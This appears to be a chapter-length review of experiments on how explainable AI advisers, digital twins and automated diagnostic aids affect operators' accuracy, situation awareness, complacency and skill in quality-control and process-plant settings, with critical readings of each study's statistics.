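*The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld, 2023) reports two experiments that simulated quality control in a chocolate factory, each with 30 people from a university's participant pool. Participants had five seconds to decide whether a mould of 81 chocolate bars contained a faulty one. Before each image, a message stated whether the AI had found a fault. In half of the experiment, a red box also marked the location of any fault the AI had found.

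The researchers simulated the AI, writing the messages and placing the boxes themselves so that they could control each type of error. In the second experiment, they made the lighting uniform and used only fractures, the hardest fault to see. The percentages below are the share of participants' decisions that were wrong.

| What the simulated AI did | Message only | Message and box |
|---|---|---|
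| Found the fault and marked it | 32.7% | 1.9% |
| Found a fault but marked an intact bar | 29.3% | 54.1% |
| Missed the fault | 43.1% | 50.9% |
| Reported a fault in a good mould | 9.5% | 6.7% |
| Passed a good mould | 2.8% | 2.2% |

Only the differences in the first two rows were statistically significant. In the second row, the AI correctly flagged a fault in the mould, but its explanation marked the wrong bar. Many participants checked that bar, saw nothing wrong with it and so passed the faulty mould.

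Eye tracking supports this account. When the box was in the wrong place, participants searched the rest of the mould for 1.6 seconds, compared with 2.6 seconds when there was no box. They looked at the real fault in 54% of these trials, compared with 75% without a box. Most participants searched beyond the box but stopped too soon.

Over the whole experiment, the boxes still cut errors from 24.3% to 12.5%, because most of them were in the right place. At the error rates in the table, the boxes would cause more missed faults than they prevented only if more than 55% of those on faulty moulds were wrong. But if a heatmap always marks the wrong place for one rare defect, inspectors may miss that defect more often even while their overall score improves.

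These results are compatible with those from Siemens. The simulated AI gave a wrong verdict or marked the wrong place in 30% of trials, while the Siemens AI made a wrong prediction on 2.5% of images, so the factory workers had far fewer chances to be misled. The participants in the chocolate study were also inexperienced and had little time. But experience may not fully protect people from being misled. Müller and colleagues cite mammography research in which computer-generated marks helped the weaker readers but made the stronger ones perform worse.

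A twin's explanation is harder to check than a box drawn around a chocolate bar in an image, because an operator cannot yet measure tomorrow's drug concentration. An explanation that the forecast depends mainly on the oxygen reading helps only if the operator can compare that reading with another probe or a sample. An explanation for a bioreactor should therefore name the measurements behind the advice and suggest an independent check. It should also make clear that ruling out the stated cause does not rule out a fault, so that the operator keeps searching if, for example, the stated cause is a pump and the pump turns out to be fine.

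### Liking, agreeing, and agreeing only when the advice is right

People who test a twin often ask operators whether they like it, or count how often operators accept its advice. Neither method measures whether operators accept the advice only when it is right. In the invented figures below, a twin makes 100 recommendations, 70 right and 30 wrong. The operator decides correctly by accepting a right recommendation or rejecting a wrong one.

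| Explanation | Right advice accepted (of 70) | Wrong advice accepted (of 30) | Agreement | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 6 | 66% | 84% |
| Persuasive | 65 | 18 | 83% | 77% |
| Easy to check | 65 | 3 | 68% | 92% |

The persuasive explanation raises agreement by 17 points, but correct decisions fall by 7. The explanation that is easy to check hardly changes agreement but produces the best decisions. A manager who chose among the three options by acceptance rate alone would pick the one with the fewest correct decisions.

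*Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues, 2026) reports a milder version of this pattern. In the study, 57 people with experience of AI or machine learning judged 20 alerts about cyberattacks on drones. The AI behind the alerts was right on 14 and wrong on six. One group saw no explanation, another had a dashboard of charts, and a third could question a chatbot that used the same evidence as the dashboard.

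Participants agreed with the AI 74% of the time without explanations, 86% with the dashboard and 89% with the chatbot. Their accuracy was 62%, 74% and 71%, respectively. Explanations helped, but someone who accepted every alert without reading it would have been right 70% of the time, almost as often as the chatbot group. Participants rated the chatbot as slightly more useful than the dashboard and trusted the two about equally. The statistical tests compared all three groups at once, so the small differences between the dashboard and the chatbot could be due to chance. The participants were not plant operators, who might be more willing to contradict an alert about equipment they know well.

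The study used two measures that separate good reliance from bad. Both require people to record their own judgement before they see the advice:

relative AI reliance = times they switched to the right advice / times they were wrong at first and the advice was right

relative self-reliance = times they kept their right judgement / times they were right at first and the advice was wrong

A well-calibrated person would score close to 1 on both AI reliance and self-reliance. Average AI reliance rose from 0.35 without explanations to 0.50 with the dashboard and 0.48 with the chatbot, so people accepted more of the advice that could have corrected their mistakes. But self-reliance fell from 0.57 without explanations to 0.29 with the dashboard and 0.11 with the chatbot. People using the chatbot who had been right at first nearly always gave up their judgement when the AI disagreed. Nguyen and colleagues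 suggest that the chatbot's fluent answers may have made it easier to accept the advice without checking the data.

They propose adding steps that make users stop and think. In a plant, the twin could withhold its diagnosis until the operator has entered one. This would also supply the data for both measures, but it takes time, so it suits a slow drift in quality better than a failing pump. A plant would also need many cases to calculate the measures. If a twin is right 98% of the time, 1,000 recommendations contain only 20 wrong ones, and the operator's first judgement will be right in only some of those. Mixing wrong recommendations into simulator exercises would be quicker, provided they are as rare as in the plant. If they are much more common, operators will be more alert, and the test will not detect automation complacency, in which people check a usually reliable system less than they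 should, given its error rate and the stakes.

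## Deciding together: an AI adviser tested in a simulated chemical plant

A disturbance in a process plant lasts longer than a circuit board inspection, in which the inspector gives one verdict and moves on to the next board. The operator's response to the disturbance changes the readings behind the next piece of advice. Collaborative intelligence is a repeated exchange in which the model diagnoses and proposes while the person judges, acts and corrects. The result of each action also tests the diagnosis, as in the bioreactor example.

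Researchers in a European project called Collaborative Intelligence for Safety-Critical systems built such an adviser and tested it with people. It is a decision support system, software that diagnoses a problem and recommends actions for a person to take or reject. The simulated plant makes 10,000 kg of formaldehyde solution an hour from methanol and air, and has 80 alarms across six sections. The adviser reads live data from the simulator and forecasts the next ten minutes. If it were connected to a real plant, it would be a digital twin allowed to recommend actions but not to take them.

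### A network of probabilities, actions and costs

Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making*, describe the core of the adviser, an influence diagram. This is a network of probabilities in which each node stands for something that can vary, such as the pressure in a tank, and each link records how one thing affects another. The diagram also contains the actions open to the operator and a utility, or value, for each possible outcome. For every action it calculates

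expected utility = sum of (probability of each outcome × utility of that outcome)

and the system recommends the action with the highest result.

Much of the diagram concerns the methanol tank. Nitrogen fills the space above the liquid to keep out air, which can ignite when mixed with methanol vapour. Too much nitrogen could burst the tank, and too little could make it collapse. Mietkiewicz and colleagues put the cost of an explosion at about $1 million. Suppose a collapse would cost the same, and take some invented chances as an example. If almost stopping the nitrogen creates a 20% chance of collapse, the expected loss is $200,000. If a very high flow creates a 2% chance of bursting the tank, the expected loss is $20,000. If a moderate flow cuts the chance of either accident to 0.1%, the expected loss is $1,000, by far the lowest of the three.

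The actual probabilities come mostly from physics. For the tank, the main equation is the gas law:

pressure = nitrogen mass × 8.314 × 1000 × 298 / (28 × gas volume)

Here 298 is the temperature in kelvin (25 °C) and 28 is the molecular mass of nitrogen. As the pump draws methanol out, the gas volume grows, and if no nitrogen comes in, the pressure falls in proportion. The diagram's safe band runs from 101,200 to 102,600 pascals. If a tank starts in the middle, at 101,900, a 1% increase in gas volume lowers the pressure to about 100,900, which is below the band. An increase of about 5% lowers it below 96,800, where serious damage is certain according to the diagram.

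The diagram stores ranges instead of exact values. To fill in the table for pressure, the researchers took 25 values from each range of nitrogen mass and gas volume, put them into the equation, and worked out how often the result fell in each range of pressure. The forecast uses ten linked copies of the network, one for each minute.

The system detects faults by looking for readings that shouldn't occur together:

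conflict = log (product of the readings' separate probabilities / their joint probability)

A positive result indicates a conflict. Suppose automatic mode is on 95% of the time and the nitrogen flow is very low 5% of the time, mostly when somebody has chosen manual. If automatic mode and very low flow were unrelated, they would coincide 4.75% of the time, but in the model they coincide only 0.9% of the time. The ratio is about 5, so its logarithm is positive. A control fault is present 1% of the time. If all three were unrelated, they would coincide 0.0475% of the time, but in the model they coincide 0.85% of the time, because a control fault produces this pattern. Including the fault lowers the ratio to about 0.06, so the logarithm becomes negative. The fault resolves the conflict, so the system reports it as the diagnosis.

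### From a range to a number

In the first test scenario, the automatic control of the nitrogen fails. The nitrogen flow drops while the pump keeps removing methanol, so the tank's pressure falls. The low flow conflicts with the automatic setting, which normally supplies about 4 m³/h, and "control valve failure" explains the conflict. The diagram then compares the possible actions, of which the best is to switch the nitrogen to manual control and set the flow between 4 and 7 m³/h.

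That is a wide range for somebody who has to enter one number. Narrower ranges would be more precise, but they would enlarge the probability tables until the calculation took too long. The researchers therefore added reinforcement-learning agents, programs that learn by trial and error. An agent makes an adjustment in the simulator and gets a score that worsens as the process moves away from its set points:

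score = −(sum of the distances between each value and its set point)

Each agent learns over many attempts which adjustments score well. It specialises in one kind of abnormal state and stays inactive until the diagram detects that state. For the nitrogen fault, the agent proposes a flow rate of 5.6 m³/h.

The operator sees the agent's number only if it lies inside the diagram's range. If the agent had proposed 9 m³/h, the system would have discarded the value and shown only the range. This rule is sensible because an engineer can check the diagram's equations, but nobody can easily inspect how the agent reached its answer. Like a PLC's limits, though, the rule misses errors inside the range, and if the diagram's diagnosis of the fault were wrong, the system would compare the agent's number with the wrong range.

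It is also unclear how much the agent adds. The midpoint of the range is 5.5, so an operator who chose the middle would have entered almost the same flow. None of the project's experiments had a group that received the diagram's advice without the agents.

The advice appears as a short list of steps, along with the fault and its likely consequences. In *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024), the operator presses a button to acknowledge the advice, and the button's box blinks whenever the advice changes. The operator still has to make the changes, and can consult the full procedure or ignore the advice. Checking first that the tank's pressure really is falling would be worthwhile, because a broken flow meter could also show a low flow. Extra nitrogen would then raise the pressure in a healthy tank.

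Some faults take more than one attempt to diagnose. In the second scenario, the main nitrogen supply fails, which at first looks like the earlier fault, so the system again attributes it to the control valve. Ten seconds later the flow still doesn't match the set point, so the system changes its diagnosis and recommends the backup supply. The backup takes two minutes to start, and in the meantime the system recommends reducing the pump's power to slow the fall in pressure. It later recommends returning the pump to automatic.

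### Four versions of the control room

*Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with 92 volunteers. Most were master's students in chemical engineering at Politecnico di Torino, and a few were doctoral students or professors. Each trained for 30 to 45 minutes and then worked in one of four versions of the control room, with 23 people per version.

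| Group | Alarms | Written procedures | AI advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All the same colour | On paper | No |
| 2 | Coloured by priority | On paper | No |
| 3 | Coloured by priority | On screen | No |
| 4 | Coloured by priority | On screen | Yes |

Everyone faced the two nitrogen faults and then a harder one, in sessions of 15 to 18 minutes. In the third scenario, a cooling system fails and the operator cannot repair it from the control room. The operator has to call for help during a flood of alarms and keep the reactor from overheating while a colleague works on the equipment. Everyone completed the scenarios in the same order, so tiredness may have made the last one harder.

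The design lets researchers isolate the effect of each change by comparing neighbouring groups. *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) makes these comparisons with data from 87 of the participants. Colouring the alarms by priority made little difference to the nitrogen faults but significantly reduced failures in the hardest scenario. Moving the procedures from paper to the screen changed little. Adding AI advice made people much faster at handling both nitrogen faults, and fewer alarms went off. In the hardest scenario, the only significant effect of the advice was that people acknowledged more alarms.

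The advice did not significantly change the failure rate in any scenario. Nearly everybody handled the easiest fault successfully without advice, which left little room for improvement.

### Faster, with some reservations

Mietkiewicz and colleagues compare 23 people without AI advice and 25 with it. Both groups had on-screen procedures, and one statistical table labels them G3 and G4, so they appear to be the third and fourth groups of the larger experiment. The comparison is therefore probably not an independent replication.

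Each time below is the average for a group of 21 people. Reaction time is how long a person took to switch the affected control to manual. Response time is how long the person took to make the main correction, such as setting the nitrogen flow. The last column gives p, the probability of a difference at least this large if the advice had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant if p is below 0.05.

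| | Without AI | With AI | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaction, scenario 1 | 276 s | 107 s | below 0.01 |
| Reaction, scenario 2 | 267 s | 63 s | below 0.01 |
| Reaction, scenario 3 | 190 s | 117 s | 0.14 |
| Response, scenario 1 | 339 s | 259 s | 0.07 |
| Response, scenario 2 | 361 s | 155 s | below 0.01 |
| Response, scenario 3 | 788 s | 680 s | 0.08 |

The gain in reaction time for the nitrogen faults is large and convincing, but some of it probably comes from earlier notice rather than quicker thinking. The adviser can name a fault before the first alarm sounds, while people without it have to wait for the alarm or spot the falling flow themselves. A simple early warning might have saved much of the same time, but no group received an early warning without the advice.

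In the hardest scenario, the AI group still reacted 73 seconds sooner on average, but reaction times varied so much between people that this could easily be chance. Overall performance did not differ between the two groups (p = 1.00).

The last row may even count against the adviser. Amazu and colleagues define response time in this scenario as survival time, which is how long a person kept the reactor under control, up to a maximum of 1,080 seconds. If the 680 and 788 seconds are survival times, the people with AI advice lost control 108 seconds sooner.

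### Two ways to measure awareness

The researchers also measured situation awareness with two methods, only one of which showed a difference. For the situation present assessment method (SPAM), a researcher asked three questions while the plant kept running, usually in the 6th, 8th and 12th minutes, and scored each spoken answer from 1 to 5. The questions covered what the person had perceived, what they understood, and what they expected to happen next.

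The situation awareness rating technique (SART) is a questionnaire that people fill in afterwards. They rate ten aspects of the experience, which fall under understanding of the situation, the demand it made on attention, and the supply of attention they had for it. The score is

SART = understanding − (demand − supply)

Mietkiewicz and colleagues found significantly lower SPAM scores in the group with AI advice. The drop was clear for the first and last questions but not for the middle one, about understanding and plans. SART ratings did not differ significantly between the groups.

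SART can miss a loss of awareness because people cannot rate what they failed to notice. Somebody who followed the steps and saw the pressure recover may sincerely report a good understanding of the event, and the loss shows only when they are asked a question such as "what will change now, and why?" SART's formula, which adds understanding and supply and subtracts demand, can also hide a loss. A person who scores 15 for understanding, 12 for demand and 18 for supply gets 21, and still gets 21 if advice lowers both understanding and demand by 3 points. The first explanation fits this study better, because none of the ten separate ratings differed significantly either.

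The SPAM result has its own weakness because the two groups got different questions. Amazu and colleagues report that people without AI advice had to say which of two alarms needed checking first, and why, while people with it had to say what the decision support system was about. The second question also differed, and the researchers could tell from the wording which group they were scoring.

The third question, which was the same for everyone, asked what would change in the system after the person's action, and why. The AI group did significantly worse on it, which is the best evidence that the loss was real. Even so, the groups were answering at different stages of the work. In scenario 2, people with AI advice switched to the backup supply about three and a half minutes into the session on average, well before the first question, while people without it took seven minutes.

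Abbas and colleagues analyse the same kind of data from 47 participants. They state in their abstract that the adviser increased awareness, but in their results the AI group scored lower on both SPAM and SART. The abstract of the journal version, *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2025), still claims an increase.

Eye tracking showed that some people in the AI group relied on the advice, some used only the written procedures, and others checked one against the other. Those who stayed closest to the agents' numbers had higher SPAM scores. These scores don't show that following the adviser makes people more aware, because two of the three questions put to this group were about the advice itself, so anyone who had read it carefully would do well.

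Reduced awareness does the most harm when advice is wrong, and the experiments hardly tested that case. The researchers built the diagram around the same three scenarios they used to test it. Apart from first attempts that the system soon replaced, its advice was right, and a person who obeyed every step would have done well. The results therefore show much about how people act on a model's proposals but little about whether they can judge and correct them, which is the other half of collaborative intelligence. A trial could test this by including a broken flow meter or a fault missing from the diagram.

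Mietkiewicz and colleagues suggest using the adviser when time is short and encouraging operators to work through the traditional procedures when it is not. The advice about procedures is reasonable. But the adviser had no clear benefit in one scenario, the hardest, which combined a time limit with a flood of alarms. The researchers also propose a "what if" display of the predicted effects of each choice, which might help with the question that the AI group answered badly.

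### Workload, pulse and pupils

According to the same paper's abstract, the adviser can reduce cognitive workload, but the evidence for this is thin. After each scenario, participants filled in the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire with six ratings, including mental demand, time pressure and effort. Frustration was significantly lower with AI advice (p = 0.04), but the overall score and the other five ratings did not differ significantly between the groups. If the adviser had no effect and the ratings were independent, there would still be about a 26% chance that at least one of the six looked significant.

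Lower frustration is plausible, since it is annoying to search through procedures while a tank loses pressure. It would also be useful in a control room, though operators could be less frustrated without having less work to do.

The researchers also took a lower heart rate as a sign of reduced stress. Smartwatch data from 31 people gave p = 0.05 on one test and 0.09 on another, so the evidence is borderline at best. The analysis used raw heart rates, so a group that happened to include more people with a slow pulse would have looked calmer.

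A later analysis of data from 41 people, *Physiological Impact Assessment of Decision Support Systems on Control Room Operators* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2025), corrected for this by taking each person's baseline into account. The AI group's average pulse was 7 to 9 beats a minute lower in every scenario, but the difference between the groups was no longer close to significant (p = 0.148). Skin temperature and skin conductance, which rises with sweating, did not differ significantly either.

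The exception was pupil size, which tends to increase with mental effort. During the critical alarms, the AI group had smaller pupils in all three scenarios (p = 0.003). Mietkiewicz and colleagues call this strong evidence of a lower cognitive load, but the result is less certain than it looks, because the statistical model treats about 90 measurements from 41 people as independent, although each person contributed up to three. Pupils also respond to brightness, so the difference may have arisen because the AI group spent more time looking at a different part of the screen.

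Even if the result holds up, smaller pupils could mean either that people had a lighter workload or that they were thinking less about the plant. The second explanation would also fit the lower SPAM scores.

### Predicting failure from the control-room logs

Because few plants would ask operators to wear eye trackers every day, Amazu and colleagues tested whether ordinary control-room logs could be used to identify operators who were about to fail. The logs record how many alarms occurred, how many the operator acknowledged, which process diagrams they opened and how fast they acted. In the nitrogen scenarios, failure meant a shutdown or a pressure that had not begun to recover, and in the third scenario it meant a dangerously hot reactor.

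They tried two models, a Bayesian network and logistic regression. The Bayesian network is like the influence diagram without the actions and utilities. Logistic regression adds up weighted measurements and converts the total into a probability of failure. The Bayesian network classified 89.5% of cases correctly and detected 78% of the failures, compared with 86% and 71% for logistic regression.

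These figures are less impressive than they look, because most failures happened in the third scenario. A rule that used no logs and simply predicted failure in scenario 3 and success in the other two would be right about 82% of the time, based on the success rates the Bayesian network gives for each group.

The number of alarms was the strongest predictor from the logs. But the models used the total for the whole session, and an overheating reactor sets off alarms, so the count partly reflects failures that had already begun. A useful warning would have to use data from only the first few minutes. The AI advice had its clearest effect on reaction time, but reaction time did not improve either model's predictions.

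The two models also differ on whether the advice helped in scenario 3, the hardest one. The table shows each model's estimated chance of success in that scenario.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 (adds coloured alarms) | Group 3 (adds on-screen procedures) | Group 4 (adds AI advice) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian network | 22% | 52% | 36% | 31% |
| Logistic regression | 31% | 38% | 43% | 45% |

In the regression, each addition helped a little, but in the Bayesian network, coloured alarms helped a great deal and the later additions lost some of the benefit. The regression treats the group number as a quantity with a single weight, so if everything else stays the same, each step from group 1 to group 4 has to push the odds in the same direction. This makes it poorly suited to showing that one addition helped and the next did harm.

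The Bayesian network is more flexible, but its estimates for each group are based on very few people. With 21 people in a group, the gap between 36% and 31% is one person. Neither model shows that AI advice helped or harmed people in scenario 3. The evidence for coloured alarms is stronger, since the direct comparison of groups 1 and 2 also found significantly fewer failures.

With the questionnaires added to the regression, the SART score became the strongest predictor and the number of alarms dropped out. The timing of SART limits how useful this result is, because people filled it in after the scenario, when many of them already knew how it had gone.

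Abbas and colleagues also tried to predict failure while the scenario was still running. They used a hidden Markov model, which uses a sequence of observations to infer a state that can't be observed directly. The observations were process values, alarms and operator actions, and one of the three hidden states corresponded to a person heading for failure. The model was 95.8% accurate in the hardest scenario, and in the examples they show, the warning came well before the failure. About two-thirds of the people in groups 3 and 4 failed that scenario, so predicting failure for everyone would be right about 66% of the time.

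They propose that the system use this prediction to decide how much to help. It might continue to advise, warn the operator about an action, alert a supervisor, or offer to take over the adjustment. Nobody has yet tested this on people. Offering to take over is problematic because the system would ask for the operator's approval just when it had calculated that the operator was no longer coping. Alerting a supervisor would be slower, but it would bring in somebody who could still judge whether the system was right.

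## What happens to attention and skill when automation is usually right

The volunteers in the formaldehyde experiment worked with their adviser for about an hour, but an operator may use a twin for years, and it will be right on nearly every shift. That record is a good reason to rely on the twin, but it also gives the operator little reason to check the twin and little practice at working without it. The operator may therefore be badly prepared when the twin fails.

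### The hardest jobs and the least practice

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described this problem in process plants long before anyone used the term "digital twin". Designers who see the operator as unreliable automate as much of the job as they can. The operator is left to monitor the automation and do whatever the designers could not automate. This remaining work is often rare and difficult, and it depends on skills that operators used to maintain by running the plant every day.

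One of these is skill with the controls. Experienced operators move a process to a new level with few adjustments and it settles smoothly, while beginners overshoot and the process swings around the target. The skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent a long time only watching may perform like a beginner. In the bioreactor, such a person might cut the sugar feed too far, restore too much, and then be unable to tell whether the temperature swings came from the failing pump or from the corrections.

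Operators also need to know how the process behaves, and Bainbridge doubts that they can learn this from lectures without practice, because people recall best what they use often. She worried that the automated plants of her time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. An operator who was 25 in 1983 is 68 now, so today's operators belong to those later generations.

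Someone who has not been controlling the process also lacks an up-to-date picture of it. Bainbridge writes that manual operators might come in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. In the earlier example of a reactor that would cause harm within 20 minutes, that preparation could use up all of that time. The operator also tends to take over when something is wrong, which calls for more skill than usual.

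Monitoring is also hard because, as Bainbridge says, citing experiments on vigilance, even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. A compulsory written log doesn't solve this, because people can copy down numbers without noticing what they are. Alarms can monitor the process instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarms fail. Checking decisions is even harder when automation, such as a predictive controller, uses more variables than a person can consider. The operator can then judge only whether the result looks acceptable.

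Bainbridge's paper bases its argument on earlier studies and contains no new experiment. Some of the support is anecdotal, such as the plant where night-shift operators switched to manual control unless managers were present. But the argument has held up. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* looked for the same problems in three fields and found that they remained even though technology had become faster and more reliable.

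Later research separates four effects that Bainbridge discusses together.

| Effect | What it could look like in the bioreactor |
|---|---|
| Automation complacency | The operator stops comparing the twin's temperature with the second thermometer |
| Automation bias | The operator follows a wrong diagnosis, or misses the failing pump because the twin gave no warning |
| Loss of situation awareness | The operator does not know that the cooling valve is almost fully open |
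| Decay of skill | The operator can no longer lower the temperature by hand without overshooting |

Measures that keep operators attentive may not preserve their skills. An operator who checks every recommendation can still lose the ability to run the process by hand.

### Complacency when there is other work to do

The first experiment to measure how complacency affects performance used a flight simulation. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people do a manual tracking task and manage fuel over four 30-minute sessions while an automated system looked for malfunctions. The automation's reliability stayed constant for some people, at either a high or a low level, and alternated between the two every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, the people whose automation had constant reliability were much worse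 than the others at spotting the malfunctions it missed.

When watching the automation was their only task, people detected its failures very well, whether or not its reliability varied. Each session lasted only half an hour, so this is consistent with Bainbridge's half-hour limit. The result suggests that complacency depends on what else a person has to do. An operator who is also answering the phone, handling alarms and looking after two other tanks may well neglect the twin first, because it has caused no problems.

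The result is a reason to schedule checks at fixed intervals, since operators are least likely to make them unprompted during a long quiet period. No plant would make a twin less accurate from time to time to keep people alert.

### Following wrong advice and missing what the aid missed

*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) reports an experiment closer to plant work. Engineering students supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system, in which valves, tanks and sensors keep the cabin's air within limits. When something failed, an automated aid sounded an alarm, named the fault and listed the steps for fixing it, which the student then carried out by hand.

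The students first spent a session learning to diagnose faults without the aid. The researchers then warned everyone that the aid could fail. During training, one group saw it handle all ten faults correctly, while the other saw it miss two of the ten. The 100-minute test contained 14 faults. The aid handled the first nine, the 11th and the 12th correctly, missed the 10th and the 13th, and gave a wrong diagnosis for the 14th.

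The researchers measured complacency directly by recording which readings each student opened. For every diagnosis they calculated

verification score = relevant readings checked / relevant readings needed to confirm the diagnosis

A student who opens three of the five readings needed to confirm a blocked valve scores 0.6, which was also the average score in the experiment. For quiet periods, the measure was the number of readings students opened per minute.

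| | Saw no misses in training | Saw two misses in training |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute in quiet periods | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Failed to notice the first fault the aid missed | 80% | 18% |
| Failed to notice the second fault the aid missed | 22% | 18% |

The percentages for the first missed fault represent 8 of 10 people and 2 of 11. The difference is large, but the groups were very small. Both groups had heard the same warning, which evidently did little by itself. After one real miss, the first group was almost as alert as the second.

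Practice with missed alarms did not help the students catch the wrong diagnosis. About 74% of them followed it, in nearly equal numbers from both groups. On earlier faults, those who followed it had checked 49% of the relevant readings on average, compared with 89% for those who caught the error. But a fifth of those who followed it had opened every reading they needed to prove it wrong, so a high verification score doesn't guarantee that a person understood the readings.

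Bahner and Manzey had already run a similar experiment with Hüper, using 24 people and wrong diagnoses instead of missed alarms. Participants who met wrong diagnoses in training later checked diagnoses more thoroughly, though still not completely. But they were no more watchful when the aid raised no alarm. Operators therefore need to experience both kinds of failure in training to guard against both.

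Professionals might be less prone to automation bias than students. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The four that did not all used experts doing tasks from their own field. Where studies of such experts did find bias, the evidence was much weaker than in the other studies. Many of the other participants were online workers who were judging matters they had no stake in, such as whether a criminal would reoffend, and had little incentive to check anything.

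Expertise does not reliably protect people from accepting wrong suggestions, though. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions reduced the share of mammograms that inexperienced readers rated correctly from 80% to 20%, and the share for very experienced readers from 82% to 46%. The radiologists were doing their own job, and because 30% of the later suggestions were wrong, they had far more chances to become suspicious than an operator with a good twin would have.

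The drone-alert study described earlier raised the possibility that people are more likely to accept advice unchecked when it is fluently worded. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* makes the same argument about language models, but none of the studies in *Augmentation or erosion?* tested this idea directly.

According to the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, complacency and automation bias occur in experts as well as beginners, and neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. The second claim seems too strong, because practice with missed alarms helped students so much in noticing the first missed fault. But it does fit the students' response to the wrong diagnosis.

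### Losing track of the process

As a twin moves from forecasting to recommending to acting, its degree of automation rises. The operator has less to do and may well have less reason to know what the process is doing. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend the idea, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, that each increase improves routine performance but makes failures worse, just as a taller tree falls harder.

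The main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis, led by Onnasch, of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. The experiments measured very different things, so the researchers worked with rankings. A rank correlation of +1 means the outcome rose with every increase in automation, and −1 means it fell each time.

| Outcome | Number of experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
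|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

All of these except workload were statistically significant. They measure how consistently the results pointed in one direction but not how much worse people performed, so a plant cannot use them to estimate how much a higher degree of automation would harm performance.

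The pattern was stronger in six experiments that compared automation for analysing information with automation that also chose or carried out actions, where the correlation with performance after a failure was −0.90. The researchers concluded that people who may have to take over should keep some part in choosing actions. This is sensible advice for a digital twin, but judging by the individual results, only two of the six experiments contributed to the correlation, and both came from Manzey's laboratory in Berlin. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reported one of them.

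The 18 experiments covered process control, aviation and other tasks, and all but four used students. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, therefore looked for the effect among licensed nuclear crews carrying out realistic procedures in a full-scope power plant simulator. Situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, and the crews did not handle failures any worse.

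Wickens and colleagues reply that the automation in this experiment, which helped crews follow procedures, never failed. It was still available when a valve in the simulated plant failed. The awareness measure tested whether operators knew which readings were important, not whether they knew the current values. With only eight crews in each condition, the experiment could also have missed a real difference. The crews' own ratings did suggest that more automation left them further out of the loop.

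The reply is convincing, because we can't learn what happens when an aid fails by studying one that keeps working. But it doesn't establish that the effect occurs in real control rooms, which Wickens and colleagues accept is an open question. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that simple experiments can settle it, because they think complex systems differ from simple ones in kind, not just in degree. In the formaldehyde experiment, people with AI advice had lower awareness, which is consistent with the meta-analysis, but most of them were students too.

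### Skills that fade and skills that never form

Evidence about skill is harder to get, because skills may take months or years to decay and the experiments above lasted hours. Studying people who learn a task with an aid from the start is easier. *The Dependency Dilemma* (Bauer, Nofer and colleagues, 2026) compared people who had a machine-learning aid with people who did not. The participants were 26 years old on average and had about five years' work experience. The aid held back the growth of its users' own decision-making skill, but this became apparent only when the aid was no longer available. How far their performance then dropped depended on how blindly they had trusted the predictions.

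A new operator who trains beside a twin is in a similar position, although this was not a study of plant operators. The new operator lacks the skills that an experienced colleague has built up and could lose. While the twin is running, the plant's production figures may look the same whichever of them is on shift.

This is a concern in factories too, though the evidence is weaker. Oppermann, Diamond and colleagues (2025) held workshops and interviews over two years with manufacturers and technology suppliers in industries including cars, aerospace and coatings. In *A conceptual model for interactive visual inspection and labeling*, they warn that workers who depend on AI inspection may gradually lose the ability to question its decisions and diagnose problems. They did not measure anyone's skill. A factory could do so cheaply by having its inspectors judge a fresh set of parts without the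 AI every six months and comparing the scores.

### When sparse checking is reasonable

An operator may leave many recommendations unchecked because checking takes time and attention from other work, rather than out of complacency. Bainbridge cites an experiment in which a computer aid made overall performance worse because the operators still made the decisions themselves and then had to check the computer.

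Suppose a twin makes 2,000 recommendations a year and 1% of them are wrong, which gives 20 errors. The operator checks 30% at random, each check takes three minutes, and a check always reveals an error:

2,000 × 0.3 × 3 minutes = 1,800 minutes = 30 hours

20 errors × 0.3 = 6 errors caught

Catching each error takes five hours of work. If the typical error wastes a few dollars' worth of sugar, it is rational for the operator to hardly check at all and spend the time on other work.

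Finding an error takes five hours of checking on average, however many recommendations the operator checks, because random checks find errors at a constant rate. If a missed error wastes less than five hours of work on average, checking nothing takes the least total time. If it wastes more, checking everything does, provided that there is time. Checking 30% at random is never the fastest choice overall in this example.

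Now suppose one missed error in 20 destroys a batch worth $1 million. Suppose also that the twin makes 200 of its recommendations in conditions at the edge of its training data, and that 12 of the 20 errors are among those 200.

| What the operator checks | Hours a year | Errors missed | Average loss a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 20 | $1,000,000 |
| 30% at random | 30 | 14 | $700,000 |
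| The 200 riskiest | 10 | 8 | $400,000 |
| Everything | 100 | 0 | $0 |

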